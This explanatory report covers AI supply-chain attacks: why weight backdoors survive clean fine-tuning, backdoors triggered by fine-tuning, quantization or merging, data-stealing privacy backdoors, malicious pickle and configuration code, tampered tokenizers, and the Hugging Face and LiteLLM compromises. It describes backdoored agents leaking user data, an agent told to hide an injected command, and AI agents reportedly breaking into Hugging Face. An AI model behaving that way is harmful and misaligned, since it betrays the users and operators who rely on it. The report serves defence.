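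### Why clean fine-tuning can leave a backdoor in place

Units that respond only to the trigger suggest a simple explanation. Suppose one hidden unit in a model computes

h = max(0, a·x + b)

and adds v·h to the model's output s. Here x is the list of numbers from the layer below, a and b determine what the unit responds to, and v determines how strongly it affects the output. The attacker has chosen a and b so that a·x + b is negative for every clean input and positive when the trigger is present. On clean inputs, h is therefore zero, and so are the gradients:

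∂L/∂v = (∂L/∂s) · h = 0

∂L/∂a = (∂L/∂s) · v · 0 · x = 0

The zero in the second line is the slope of max(0, ·) when its argument is negative. The gradient for b is zero for the same reason. A small change to any of these weights doesn't change the model's output on a clean input, so training on clean inputs doesn't change the weights.

Only weight decay still acts on the unit. This is a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With a learning rate η and a decay rate λ, it changes a weight w as follows:

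w ← (1 − ηλ) · w

If η is 0.00001 and λ is 0.01, each step removes one ten-millionth of the weight. After 10,000 steps, the weight has kept

(1 − 0.0000001)^10,000 ≈ 99.9%

of its size. Halving it would take about 7 million steps. If the insurer's engineer went through the 20,000 letters three times in batches of 32, that would be fewer than 2,000 steps.

The gradient becomes nonzero once the training data include the trigger with a correct label, because h is then positive. That is why the clean-up examples in Souly and colleagues' experiments, which trained directly against the planted behaviour, worked so well. But a user who doesn't know the trigger can't write such examples.

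The same unit may also explain why the Swedish detector made more mistakes but did not favor any particular one. A user who replaces the later layers also replaces v with a random starting value. Training on clean data never corrects this value, because h is zero on that data, so the trigger pushes the output in an arbitrary direction. An attacker who wants the insurer's classifier to choose a specific category also has to overcome this.

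In real networks, fine-tuning usually changes the earlier layers too, and so changes x. The unit may then stop responding to the trigger, or it may start responding to clean inputs, in which case it gets a gradient and training corrects it.

Triggers also share features with ordinary inputs. A network may detect a yellow sticker using the same edges and colours it uses to detect signs, so fine-tuning that changes those features also changes the backdoor. Gu and colleagues found dedicated trigger detectors in the first layer of a handwritten-digit classifier, but in the traffic-sign models such detectors appeared only in the last of the early layers.

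Many language models also use smoother functions than max(0, ·), which are almost never exactly zero, so the gradients are tiny instead of absent. Popular training methods such as Adam partly compensate for small gradients by dividing each one by its recent typical size. If a tiny gradient kept the same sign, 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 could move a weight by about 0.1, more than the size of most weights in a large language model, though the steps would mostly cancel out if the sign kept changing. The argument from a single unit therefore explains how a backdoor can survive, but experiments are needed to measure how often this happens.

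### What the experiments found

Some older experiments suggested that fine-tuning removes backdoors. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 attack called Latent Backdoor, whose success rate fell from 99% to 0% when the user fine-tuned every layer. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller, 2024) proposed fine-tuning on a small clean dataset as a defence.

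Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, found the opposite for AI agents. They gave open language models a backdoor that makes an agent send the user's private information to an attacker's server, then fine-tuned the models on clean data.

In a customer service test, the team planted the backdoor by training models on shop tasks, half of them poisoned. It then fine-tuned the models on 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 clean examples that mixed airline tasks with general tool use. The attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. In a web browsing test, the team poisoned a quarter of the examples and then fine-tuned on the same dataset with the poison removed. The success rate stayed at 100%. Meanwhile, the agents at first got better at their ordinary tasks, so a user would have thought the fine-tuning was going well.

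Reinforcement learning didn't help either. Starting from a model with 5% poisoned data, the team rewarded the agent for completing 200 clean shop tasks. After three rounds, its success rate on ordinary tasks had risen from 35% to 45%, but the attack's success rate had only fallen from 99.7% to 99.6%. The reward depended only on whether the agent finished the task, so an agent that leaked data along the way could still earn it.

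The high share of poisoned training data makes these results less surprising. An outsider could hardly poison a quarter or half of somebody else's training data, although an attacker who publishes their own model can easily poison that much of their own. The airline test also had only 25 tasks, which the team ran three times each.

Boisvert and colleagues also tried a defence called Watch the Weights, which subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and extracts the main directions of change. It records how strongly the model's internal activity lines up with those directions on clean data, then flags any later task that falls outside the recorded range. The defence flagged every triggered task, but it also flagged 97% of the harmless customer service tasks and 100% of the harmless browsing tasks, so it could not distinguish triggered browsing tasks from harmless ones.

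The team blames the poor results on the clean data used to set the normal range, saying it differed too much from the agents' real tasks. Data closer to those tasks might give better results, but few users have it. Comparing weights also requires a base model without the backdoor. If users compare their fine-tuned model with the tampered base they downloaded, both contain the backdoor, and the difference mostly reflects the users' own training.

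Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, found that a backdoor only partly survived fine-tuning. Its trigger is the length of the input, so the attacker doesn't have to insert any suspicious words. They trained a model on coding tasks so that it would reveal its system prompt, the developer's private instructions, whenever the input passed a certain length. After they fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic, the attack's success rate fell to about 40%. The model sorted 91.55% of the articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean base, so a developer couldn't have detected the backdoor from the model's accuracy.

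Some triggers share features with ordinary inputs, and length is an extreme case. Any clean article above the threshold contains the trigger but has a normal answer, so training on the news data may have weakened the backdoor. In a separate experiment, Wen and colleagues added such conflicting examples to the poisoned training data. With 100 of them, the success rate was 78% when the trigger was an exact length, but still 95% when it was a minimum length.

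These findings are more compatible than they seem, because fine-tuning changed different things in each experiment. Latent Backdoor relied on layers that its designers expected the user to freeze, and it failed when the user fine-tuned them. In Boisvert and colleagues' browsing test, the clean data came from the same source as the poisoned data, so fitting it required little change to the features the backdoor used. Switching from writing code to sorting news probably changed more of those features.

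Jin and colleagues found some direct evidence for this explanation. They planted backdoors in image models while training them on the task that the victim would later fine-tune them for. The better a model had learned the task before fine-tuning, the more of the backdoor tended to survive (a correlation of 0.54). But learning the task wasn't enough on its own. With an earlier attack, accuracy on the task reached 68% during poisoning, yet the attack succeeded only 12% of the time after fine-tuning.

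### Backdoors that fine-tuning switches on

An attacker can also make a user's fine-tuning activate the harmful behaviour. The attacker simulates this fine-tuning while training the model, and adjusts the weights so that the published model behaves normally but misbehaves once a user fine-tunes it.

In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in small open language models that activate when a user fine-tunes the model, so the attacker needs no trigger in the input. They fine-tuned tampered models for 2,000 steps on each of four harmless public datasets. The table shows how often a tampered Phi-2 model inserted an advertisement into its answers, and how often two versions of Llama 3.2 3B complied with harmful requests.

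| User's fine-tuning data | Advertisement, tampered Phi-2 | Harmful answers, tampered Llama | Harmful answers, ordinary Llama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.3% | 3.1% | 4.4% |
| General instructions | 0.6% | 55.5% | 11.0% |
| Code | 47.2% | 89.9% | 42.7% |
| Mathematics | 65.3% | 94.7% | 24.2% |
| Medical questions | 43.8% | 92.1% | 22.5% |

The last column shows that ordinary fine-tuning weakens even an untampered model's refusals, so the attack accounts for only part of the increase in harmful answers. The advertisements are clearer evidence of tampering, because an untampered Phi-2 never produced them. The advertising attack almost completely failed after fine-tuning on general instructions, probably because those examples taught the model to answer everyday questions without an advertisement. Gloaguen and colleagues note that the planted behaviour appears only if it doesn't conflict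 with what the user is teaching the model.

Planting the advertisement also lowered Phi-2's score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 76.3% to 66.5%. A user could notice this drop by comparing the model with an untampered version, if one exists.

Testing the model again after fine-tuning should reveal a behaviour that needs no trigger. Jin and colleagues' attack is harder to find because it requires both fine-tuning and a trigger. On a set of satellite photographs, the trigger worked 0.01% of the time in the published model and 87% of the time after the victim fine-tuned every layer on clean data. Four earlier attacks worked 2% to 22% of the time after the same fine-tuning.

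However, the attacker has to predict the victim's task fairly accurately. The attack carried over to a different collection of satellite photographs, where the trigger changed the model's answer to the intended one 87%, 49% or 40% of the time, depending on the type of image model. But when the attacker prepared for photographs of house numbers and the victim fine-tuned on handwritten digits, the rate fell to 0.04%. This is a serious limitation for an attacker who publishes a general-purpose model without knowing who will use it, but less so for one targeting a particular company.

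### Weights that record the user's data

An attacker can also prepare a model so that its weights store private data from the user's fine-tuning. Feng and Tramèr (2024) studied this attack in *Privacy Backdoors: Stealing Data with Corrupted Pretrained Models*.

It works because a training step can write a copy of an example into the weights. Take the hidden unit from earlier, and write g for the derivative of the loss with respect to a·x + b. When the unit is active, one plain gradient step changes its weights by

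Δa = −η g x  and  Δb = −η g

Dividing Δa by Δb therefore gives x. If x is (3, 5) and ηg is 0.001, then Δa is (−0.003, −0.005) and Δb is −0.001, so the division gives (3, 5). The attacker needs only the weights from before and after the step, and already has the earlier ones because they published them.

In an ordinary model, this reveals little because thousands of examples change the same weights and their traces mix. An attacker can reduce the mixing by preparing units that respond to very few examples. In a deeper layer, x is the model's internal representation of a letter, so the attacker would still have to work out the text from it. They would also need the fine-tuned weights, so the attack is most dangerous for people who publish their fine-tuned models. The insurer keeps its classifier on its own server, so an attacker would first have to steal it.

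Some attackers only want to find out whether a particular record was in the training data, such as whether the insurer's file of suspected fraud included a certain customer's letter. This is called membership inference. *Privacy Backdoors: Enhancing Membership Inference through Poisoning Pre-trained Models* (2024) reports that tampering with a base model makes such inferences much more precise. The method worked on image encoders and two common types of language model. Gloaguen and colleagues also cite work from 2025 in which an attacker tampers with a language model and later recovers a user's training data from the fine-tuned version.

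The membership study recommends that publishers release checksums (hashes) of their files and that users insist on them. Checksums would expose an altered copy of a well-known model, but they don't protect users if the original publisher is the attacker. Ordinary tests of a model's answers may not help either, since a model can record data without answering any question wrongly.

### Adapters, merged models and compressed versions

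Many users download a model in one form and run it in another, so the version they test may differ from the one they deploy.

Some people download an adapter, a small file of extra weights that gives a base model a new skill. If an adapter contains a backdoor, testing the base model alone can't reveal it. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) cites earlier work in which malicious adapters kept both their useful skill and their backdoor after being combined with harmless ones.

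The base model may also contain the backdoor. A LoRA adapter leaves the base model's weights unchanged, so the hidden unit in the example would keep its full size, though the adapter might change the unit's inputs. In a single run with LoRA, Jin and colleagues' backdoor worked 55% of the time after the victim trained 2.5% of the weights.

Other users merge two models to combine their skills. Suppose both started from the same base θ₀, and that fine-tuning changed the attacker's model by Δ₁ and the other by Δ₂. A simple merge is a weighted average:

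θ = θ₀ + αΔ₁ + (1 − α)Δ₂

If α is one half, the merged model contains half of each change. This may weaken an ordinary backdoor, but an attacker can design Δ₁ so that the harmful behaviour appears only when somebody scales Δ₁ down.

Compression gives attackers a similar opportunity. Quantization, the most common kind, rounds the weights so that they take up less memory. Suppose a hidden unit affects a harmful output through two weights, 0.76 and −0.74, which add up to only 0.02. If the compressed format can store only multiples of 0.5, the weights become 1 and −0.5, and their total rises to 0.5. Real formats round much more finely, but they round billions of weights. Pruning, which deletes weights or whole layers that seem unimportant, can also stop weights from cancelling out.

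Researchers have studied such attacks on quantization since at least 2021, usually one type of compression at a time. Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026), in *All-in-One*, made models that misbehave after any of several changes. The planted behaviours were answering harmful requests, inserting a brand name and activating a backdoor. The team tested every combination of four language models, these three behaviours and 13 methods of quantizing, pruning or merging. In 137 of the 156 combinations, the attack succeeded at least 20% of the time after the change. It also worked with some compression methods that the team hadn't prepared for.

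A threshold of 20% is low, so the count of 137 is better evidence of how widely the attack works than of how reliably it works. Even 20% is high enough to matter for a model that answers thousands of questions a day. The models were also small, with at most 8 billion weights.

Zhan and colleagues urge users to evaluate models in the form in which they will deploy them. The insurer would therefore repeat its usual tests on the final compressed file, which takes little extra work because the tests already exist. This would reveal a behaviour that compression alone activates, but not one that also needs a secret trigger.

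### Backdoors found in the wild

Nobody knows how many published models contain backdoors in their weights. In all the experiments above, the researchers planted the backdoors themselves. Boisvert and colleagues used synthetic environments, and Wen and colleagues used open models and public datasets without targeting any deployed system. Their results show what an attacker could do, but they don't measure how often attackers have done it.

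Real cases would be hard to count because a backdoor in the weights consists of ordinary numbers, and an investigator who doesn't know the trigger could test a model for a long time without setting it off. If a tampered model complied with harmful requests after fine-tuning, a user could easily blame the fine-tuning. In Gloaguen and colleagues' tests, even the untampered Llama model complied with 43% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on code.

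Counts of malicious models on public hubs usually measure how many files contain code that runs when someone opens them, not how many have backdoored weights. Such a file can do damage even if its weights are clean.

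## Malicious code in model files and repositories

A backdoor in the weights can change only what a model outputs. A backdoor in the insurer's classifier will make it misfile certain letters, but can't open other files on the server or send them anywhere. Malicious code in a model file runs as an ordinary program, with the same permissions as the software that loads the model. On the insurer's server, it could copy customers' letters, steal passwords or install a way for the attacker to return. The code needs no trigger, and the classifier may still sort letters correctly, so tests of the model's answers may not reveal the attack.

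The difference is smaller for AI agents. The backdoored agents that Hu and colleagues trained could download and run an attacker's program, because the software around them let them issue commands. But the harmful behaviour was still in the weights, so a scanner that looks for code in model files would have found none.

### What a download contains

An engineer who downloads a model from a hub gets a repository, which is a folder of files with a record of past changes.

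| Part | What it does | What an attacker could do by changing it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Hold the numbers that training produced | Plant a backdoor or, in some formats, run code |
| Configuration | Sets the architecture and other options, and often names the categories | Swap labels or, if the loading software has a flaw, run code |
| Tokenizer | Converts text to numbers and back | Change the text that goes into the model or comes out |
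| Prompt template | Arranges a conversation in the form a chat model expects | Add instructions that the user doesn't see |
| Code | Defines an architecture that standard software doesn't support | Run any program |

Many repositories include code for a legitimate reason. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, supports many architectures, but a developer who invents a new one may have to supply the code for it. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly half of the top 60 text-generation models on Hugging Face require users to run such code. The paper also cites a survey of five platforms that counted more than 45,000 repositories with code that runs automatically, and notes that none of the platforms isolates this code from the rest of the computer.

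Transformers does not run a repository's code by default. A user can allow it with the trust_remote_code setting, and has little choice if the model won't load without that code.

### Pickle and safetensors

Loading even a file of weights can run code if the file uses pickle, Python's built-in format for saving almost any object. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and Python executes them in order when it loads the file. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *DITTO* that these instructions can import a function by name, call it with arguments stored in the file, and alter existing objects.

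Ordinary models need these abilities. To rebuild a table of weights, for example, a file may import a function from a machine learning library and call it with the table's dimensions. But a file can also import and call a function that runs system commands, so an attacker can add such a call. The call usually happens during loading, before the model has processed any input. Other malicious files act only when someone uses the model. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) reports 41 malicious models found on Hugging Face, of which 22 acted during loading and 19 when the model ran.

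The safetensors format stores no instructions for the loader to run. A safetensors file has a header that lists the name, dimensions, number type and position of each table of weights, followed by the numbers, which the loader copies into memory. Those numbers can still contain a backdoor, and safetensors does not protect the configuration, tokenizer, template and code, which are in separate files.

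Few popular new repositories still use pickle. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 that had more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found pickle-based models in 929 of them (9.3%). These included models from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, so a user can't avoid pickle just by choosing well-known publishers.

Users who need a pickle file can open it with a loader that permits only functions on an approved list. PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, includes one. Another loader, PickleBall, works out which functions each library needs and blocks the rest. In tests, it blocked all 84 malicious models but also 51 of 252 harmless ones. Users of a wrongly blocked model have to find another model or turn the protection off.

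### A configuration file that could run code

In February 2026, the security company Pluto Security reported a flaw in Transformers (CVE-2026-4372) that let a configuration file run code even when trust_remote_code was off. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* explains that Transformers copied every field of a downloaded configuration file into its own settings, including internal ones that users were never meant to change. One internal setting could name a repository of optimised code for part of the model's arithmetic. An attacker could therefore publish a model with clean weights in safetensors format and use its configuration file to make Transformers download and run code from another repository without warning the user.

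The attack worked only if the victim had a Transformers version from 4.56.0 through the 5.2 releases, had installed the optional kernels package, and loaded a model with a malicious configuration. Hugging Face released version 4.56.0 on 29 August 2025 and fixed the flaw 187 days later, in version 5.3.0, on 4 March 2026. The fixed version ignores the dangerous fields in configuration files and requires the user's permission to run optimised code from outside Hugging Face's official collection.

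Hugging Face fixed the flaw within ten days of the report, but users had little reason to update quickly. The release notes listed a security vulnerability among routine repairs without stating its severity. The catalogue entry appeared on 24 May, 81 days after the fix. Nearly three months after the fix, people and automated systems were still downloading vulnerable versions 7 to 8 million times a week.

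Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions during the exposure. That is far more than the number of computers at risk, because an automated system may download a new copy every time it builds software. The kernels package had only about 1.7 million downloads in the same period. Even a computer with both packages was safe unless somebody loaded a malicious model on it. Pluto Security names no victims of the flaw and no malicious model that used it, so the number of victims is unknown and could be zero.

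Pluto Security replies that the need for the kernels package concentrated the risk on machines with graphics processors, where the package is common. These machines often hold cloud passwords and valuable data. This is plausible, but Pluto Security's claim that every such machine has kernels by default is hard to reconcile with 1.7 million downloads.

A similar flaw in PyTorch's restricted loader, disclosed in April 2025, let a specially made file run code despite the restriction. Pluto Security therefore advises users to treat loading any model as running a program, whatever the safety settings. The insurer's engineer could load new models in an isolated environment with no passwords or outgoing network connection. Malicious code might still run there, but it would have little to steal and no way to send it out.

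### Altered tokenizers and templates

An attacker can alter a model's output by changing its tokenizer, without running any code during loading. A language model produces a sequence of numbers, which the tokenizer's vocabulary turns into pieces of text. *Tokenizer Tampering* (Divyanshu, 2026) replaced the text of single entries in the vocabulary of Phi-4, an open model. The model still produced the same numbers, but the software around it received different text. Schneier's swap of "gun" and "turtle" works the same way, except that a tokenizer has tens of thousands of labels to choose from.

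Divyanshu, who published the work for the security company HiddenLayer, demonstrated three attacks on an agent. One sent every web address the model wrote through a server that the attacker controlled. Another replaced a harmless command with one that deleted a file. In the third, the altered entry added a command to every action the agent took, which sent out the passwords stored on the machine. The attacker's server also replied with an instruction telling the model not to mention the added command.

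The attack works with safetensors and with two other common formats, ONNX and GGUF. It survives fine-tuning, which normally leaves the vocabulary unchanged. NVIDIA has warned about the same weakness, noting that the tokenizer is a plain-text file and much easier to modify than weights. According to ControlPlane's *Tampered Tokenizers*, HiddenLayer knew of no public scanner that could detect such changes.

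These attacks are demonstrations, and some versions would be easy to notice because the altered entry affects every output that uses it. Anyone with the publisher's original file can also find the change by comparing the two files. The insurer's classifier produces four scores and no text, so none of the three attacks would work on it, although a changed vocabulary could still make it misread letters.

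Chat models also depend on a template that combines the user's message with earlier messages and the developer's instructions before the model processes them. Promptfoo's *Covert Template System Backdoor* describes a 2026 paper, *BadTemplate*, whose attack plants a backdoor by editing this template, without any training. Promptfoo attributes the result to the paper and doesn't claim that anyone has reproduced it.

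### Lookalike repositories

Attackers can get people to download a malicious repository by giving it a name that people will mistake for a trusted one. In May 2026, HiddenLayer found a repository on Hugging Face that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter and copied its description almost word for word. The repository contained a program that stole browser data, passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

The repository became one of the most popular on the site, with more than 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports HiddenLayer's view that these figures "were almost certainly artificially inflated". Pluto Security cites the same download count, without this warning, as evidence that malicious models can reach a mass audience. Victims had to run a script from the repository themselves, so a genuine download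 didn't necessarily lead to an infection.

In a study presented in June 2025, researchers compared 1,020,755 models on Hugging Face with the 100 most downloaded. They identified 1,574 "potentially malicious" lookalikes, but only 10.4% of these, about 164, had suspicious and harmful characteristics. The count of 1,574 therefore seems to reflect mainly similar names.

Similar names often have innocent explanations, such as Meta's naming rule for models built on Llama 3. But a comparison with the 100 most downloaded models would miss imitations of less popular or newly released ones. The same researchers found 625 lookalike datasets and 302 lookalike organisations. In a sample of the datasets, 42.2% showed signs of deliberate impersonation. Among the organisations, 4.8% showed explicit malicious intent.

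### Abandoned account names

A user can also download the wrong model despite typing the correct name. On Hugging Face, a model's full name consists of the account name and the model name. When somebody deletes an account, its name becomes available again. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that an attacker could register the old account name, upload a different model under the same full name, and wait for existing software to download it.

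If the owner deletes the account, the model stops loading, and users may notice before anyone takes the name. A takeover is harder to notice if the owner first transfers the model to another account, because Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old name to the new one and users' software keeps working. If the owner later deletes the old account, a stranger can register its name and create a model with the same name as the original. The redirection then stops, and users get the stranger's model without any interruption.

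Unit 42 tested this attack on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which let customers run models from Hugging Face. On each platform, the team found models whose Hugging Face accounts no longer existed, registered one of the abandoned names, and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to its servers. When the team deployed the models, it gained access to the machines running them, though on Google's platform it reached only a container with limited access to the rest of the system. The team then removed the malicious code. It also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models under account names that could be registered again.

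After Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, Google began daily scans for models with missing accounts and stopped customers from deploying them. Developers can protect themselves by specifying the exact version of a model as well as its name. Each version has an identifier computed from its contents, so if a stranger takes over the name and uploads different files, a request for the old version fails. The insurer could also check the base model and keep its own copy. Neither measure helps if the version it chose was already malicious.

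### What file scanners catch and miss

Most scanners search a pickle file's instructions for functions listed as dangerous, without running the file. Hugging Face uses one such scanner, PickleScan. Ali and Case compared it with three other scanners and with their own tool, ModelShield, which loads and runs each model in isolation and records the system calls it makes. They tested all five tools on the same 84 malicious and 252 harmless files that PickleBall had been tested on. They then tried the four scanners on the 41 malicious models that ModelShield had found among 105,000 uploads to Hugging Face in spring 2026.

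| Tool | Caught, of 84 malicious files | False alarms, of 252 harmless files | Caught, of 41 malicious uploads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PickleScan | 79 | 16 | 23 |
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 | 12 |
| ModelAudit | 82 | 91 | 38 |
| Fickling | 2 | 252 | 33 |
| ModelShield | 47 | 0 | 41 |

PickleScan caught 94% of the older collection but only 56% of the uploads, and ModelScan's rate fell from 89% to 29%. Both relied on incomplete lists of dangerous functions and couldn't read some file types. Fickling did badly on the older collection largely because it couldn't read PyTorch's packaging.

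ModelShield itself selected the uploads, so its perfect score on them isn't a fair comparison. Most of the 37 files it missed in the older collection were harmless. In 23 of them the code ran but did nothing harmful (16 only printed a message), and another contained no malicious code. Many of the "malicious" files in the collection therefore seem to be tests or demonstrations. The same may be true of most of the 41 uploads, since Ali and Case describe only two as real-world malware. One of those two gave an attacker remote control of the victim's computer, and was downloaded 108 times in the three days before ModelShield detected it.

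Because malicious models are rare, even a modest rate of false alarms produces far more false warnings than real ones. Ali and Case ran all four scanners on 10,000 of the models. At least one scanner flagged 565 of them, but manual inspection confirmed only 8 of those as malicious, about one in 70. ModelShield caught five of the eight. It missed two because they crashed during loading before the malicious code ran, and a third because that model read a sensitive file but did nothing with it.

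Qin and colleagues found even more false alarms on pickle files, with PickleScan wrongly flagging 177 of 706 harmless models. Hugging Face had no scan results for most of these models, so they may not be typical. But the team also inspected all 21 files in its survey that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe", and none was malicious. Most were image-recognition models that used a function attackers also use.

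A list of functions can't separate these cases, because the same function may be harmless in one file and dangerous in another. Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, traces how a file would use each suspicious function without running it, then uses a language model to classify the use as legitimate or not. On their own collection of 92 malicious and 959 harmless models, it detected every malicious one and flagged an average of 0.7% of the harmless ones. If 8 in every 10,000 files were malicious, that rate would produce about 70 false alarms for every 8 real detections. A person could check that many, but DITTO needs testing on files its developers didn't choose.

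Warnings also have little effect if developers don't act on them. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) found references in open-source code to 3,757 of the 16,977 models that the security company Protect AI had flagged in a public database. In the common patterns of use, it found no code that checked where a model came from. A flag doesn't prove that a model is malicious. With so many false alarms elsewhere, some of these developers may have been right to keep using the models, but they couldn't know that without checking.

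### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

Hubs also process the files people upload, so a malicious file can be used to attack the hub itself. In July 2026, intruders used a malicious dataset to break into Hugging Face. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the dataset exploited two flaws in its data-processing software to run code on one of its machines. The intruders then gained deeper control of that machine, stole credentials for cloud services and internal server clusters, and spread to several of those clusters over a weekend. OpenAI later concluded that its own AI agents had probably carried out the attack.

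Hugging Face confirmed unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models, datasets or hosted applications, and said it had "verified clean" its own published software. The company closed both entry points, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It advised users to replace their own access tokens as a precaution, since anyone who holds a publisher's token may be able to upload files in that publisher's name.

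The finding about public models is Hugging Face's own assessment, made within days of the attack, when the company was still working out whether the intruders had reached customers' data. It didn't explain how it had checked the public repositories. The site has millions of models, and it would be hard to rule out a small change to one of them without comparing every file with a trusted record.

Tampering on Hugging Face could also have reached people who never use the site, because Google's and Microsoft's platforms and the data-science site Kaggle offer models from it. If the insurer had saved its base model, or just the hashes of the files, before July, it could compare them with the hub's current files and detect any later change without relying on Hugging Face's assurance. A user who first downloaded the model after the attack has no earlier copy to compare, and would need hashes or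 signatures that the publisher keeps outside the hub.

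## Breaking in through the developer's staff, accounts and software

If an attacker has taken over a publisher, the publisher's hashes and signatures don't help, because they will match whatever files the attacker releases. The attacker doesn't need to take over the whole organisation, because a developer's computers accept certain changes from certain people and programs. Anyone who can act as one of them, by stealing a password or getting hired, can make the same changes.

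| Position | What it can change | What could happen to the insurer's classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labeller | The labels on training examples | It learns to file letters with a certain footer as routine claims |
| Engineer | Training code, choice of data, saved weights | It learns almost anything that training can teach |
| Software the developer uses | Whatever the machine running it can reach | The software copies passwords or swaps the model file |
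| Release account | The published files | The insurer downloads a different model from the one the lab tested |
| Operator | The system prompt, filters and list of categories | Claims and complaints trade places within seconds |

A labeller can change the least, but that may be enough for an attack, since Souly and colleagues needed only a few dozen poisoned examples in their fine-tuning experiments. An engineer can do more, including hiding a change from later tests. An operator can make a change that takes effect immediately, without training the model, though users may notice it just as quickly.

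A stolen account that can publish a lab's models can be as useful to an attacker as a job at the lab. In November 2023, researchers at the security company Lasso searched public repositories on Hugging Face and on GitHub, a site where developers share source code. They found 1,681 exposed access tokens, strings that log a program in without a password. According to VentureBeat's *Hugging Face dodged a cyber-bullet with Lasso Security’s help*, the tokens gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, and 655 users' tokens allowed changes as well as reading. The researchers gained full access to the repositories of Llama 2, Bloom and Pythia, and could have replaced these base models, which many others build on.

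### The first LiteLLM compromise

Attackers twice published malicious versions of LiteLLM in 2026. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that passes an application's requests to AI models from different companies. Its maker doesn't train those models, but the gateway often stores users' keys to several AI services, and users' prompts and the models' answers pass through it.

The March attack began with Trivy, a program that checks other software for security flaws. On 19 March, a group called TeamPCP used one of Trivy's service accounts (accounts for automated work) to publish a malicious version, according to BoostSecurity Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026). The group also redirected 75 of the 76 version tags on the component that runs Trivy inside GitHub. A tag is a label, such as "version 2", that points to a particular copy of the code. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became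 the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that the redirected tags pointed to the attackers' own release, so a user could ask for a familiar version and get the malicious one.

LiteLLM ran Trivy in its release pipeline, the automated steps that test, build and publish each new version. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), the company's account of the incident by two of its executives, gave three reasons why this was so damaging. The pipeline didn't specify which version of Trivy to use, all its steps shared one environment, and that environment contained permanent credentials for publishing new versions. As a result, the scanner could read those credentials, although it only needed to read code.

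On 24 March the attackers bypassed the pipeline and uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main public index of Python software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that PyPI blocked them after they had been live for about 40 minutes, and that nobody had altered the project's main source code. Users of the official Docker image, a package containing the program and everything it needs to run, were safe because the company builds it from fixed versions of its components. People who had never chosen LiteLLM could still be affected if they installed another program that required LiteLLM but didn't specify which version.

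The malware had a bug that made it use up the computer's memory. Snyk reports that an engineer whose machine froze traced the problem to LiteLLM and published his findings. Without the bug, the malicious versions might have remained available longer.

It is less clear how much the attackers stole. In August, the security company Hudson Rock analysed a stolen 153-gigabyte archive and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon's cloud business and Samsung, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). A link to a domain doesn't prove that attackers got into that company's systems. SOCRadar (2026) says the August findings show that the exposure began before the 40-minute window, while Corgea (2026) says they change what is known about the incident's scale but not about its cause. All of these firms sell security services.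 Trend Micro says TeamPCP's campaign did not specifically target AI infrastructure and reached LiteLLM through the tools its developers used.

The company replaced its credentials, locked many of its build components to specific versions, and checked its previous 20 releases. It then began running unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing in separate environments. It also switched from permanent publishing passwords to short-lived credentials that the pipeline requests for each release, and signed its Docker images so that users could check that the images came from the company.

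IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that by October only an account tied to one laptop in the office could publish a release. These changes addressed the causes of the March attack, since a malicious scanner would no longer find a permanent publishing password.

### The second LiteLLM compromise

On 21 October the company's own pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0. The company first said that the attacker had probably entered an internal copy of LiteLLM through a recently patched flaw and found GitHub tokens in its logs, but it published a different explanation two days later. LiteLLM (2026) calls the later account the "canonical source of truth" and warns that parts of the earlier updates were inaccurate or incomplete.

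The later account, in The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), starts in May, when the company mistakenly put online a file containing the master key to an internal platform for running AI agents. The agents used a GitHub token to propose changes to the company's code.

| Date and time (UTC) | What happened | Which safeguard failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
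| 27 May | The company published the master key by accident | Staff quickly replaced the file and listed the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it |
| 10 October | The attacker entered the platform with the key and took the GitHub token | The token belonged to the organisation's owner and had the owner's full powers |
| 10 October, 22:11 | The attacker ran jobs on temporary branches (side copies of the code) to obtain two engineers' tokens | Jobs on these branches could reach the engineers' tokens |
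| 21 October, 10:08 to 11:08 | The attacker overrode the rules protecting the code and pointed the pipeline at a lookalike repository | The owner's powers included overriding those rules |
| 21 October, 11:39 | The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another | That week the company had allowed any two engineers to start and approve a release, without the office laptop |
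| 21 October, 11:53 | The attacker deleted the pipeline's records | The stolen accounts had the power to delete them |

The key worked for 136 days after the company published it, and cancelling it at any time before 10 October would have blocked this route. The theft would also have been much less serious if the key had only let its holder propose changes, because someone at the company would still have had to accept them.

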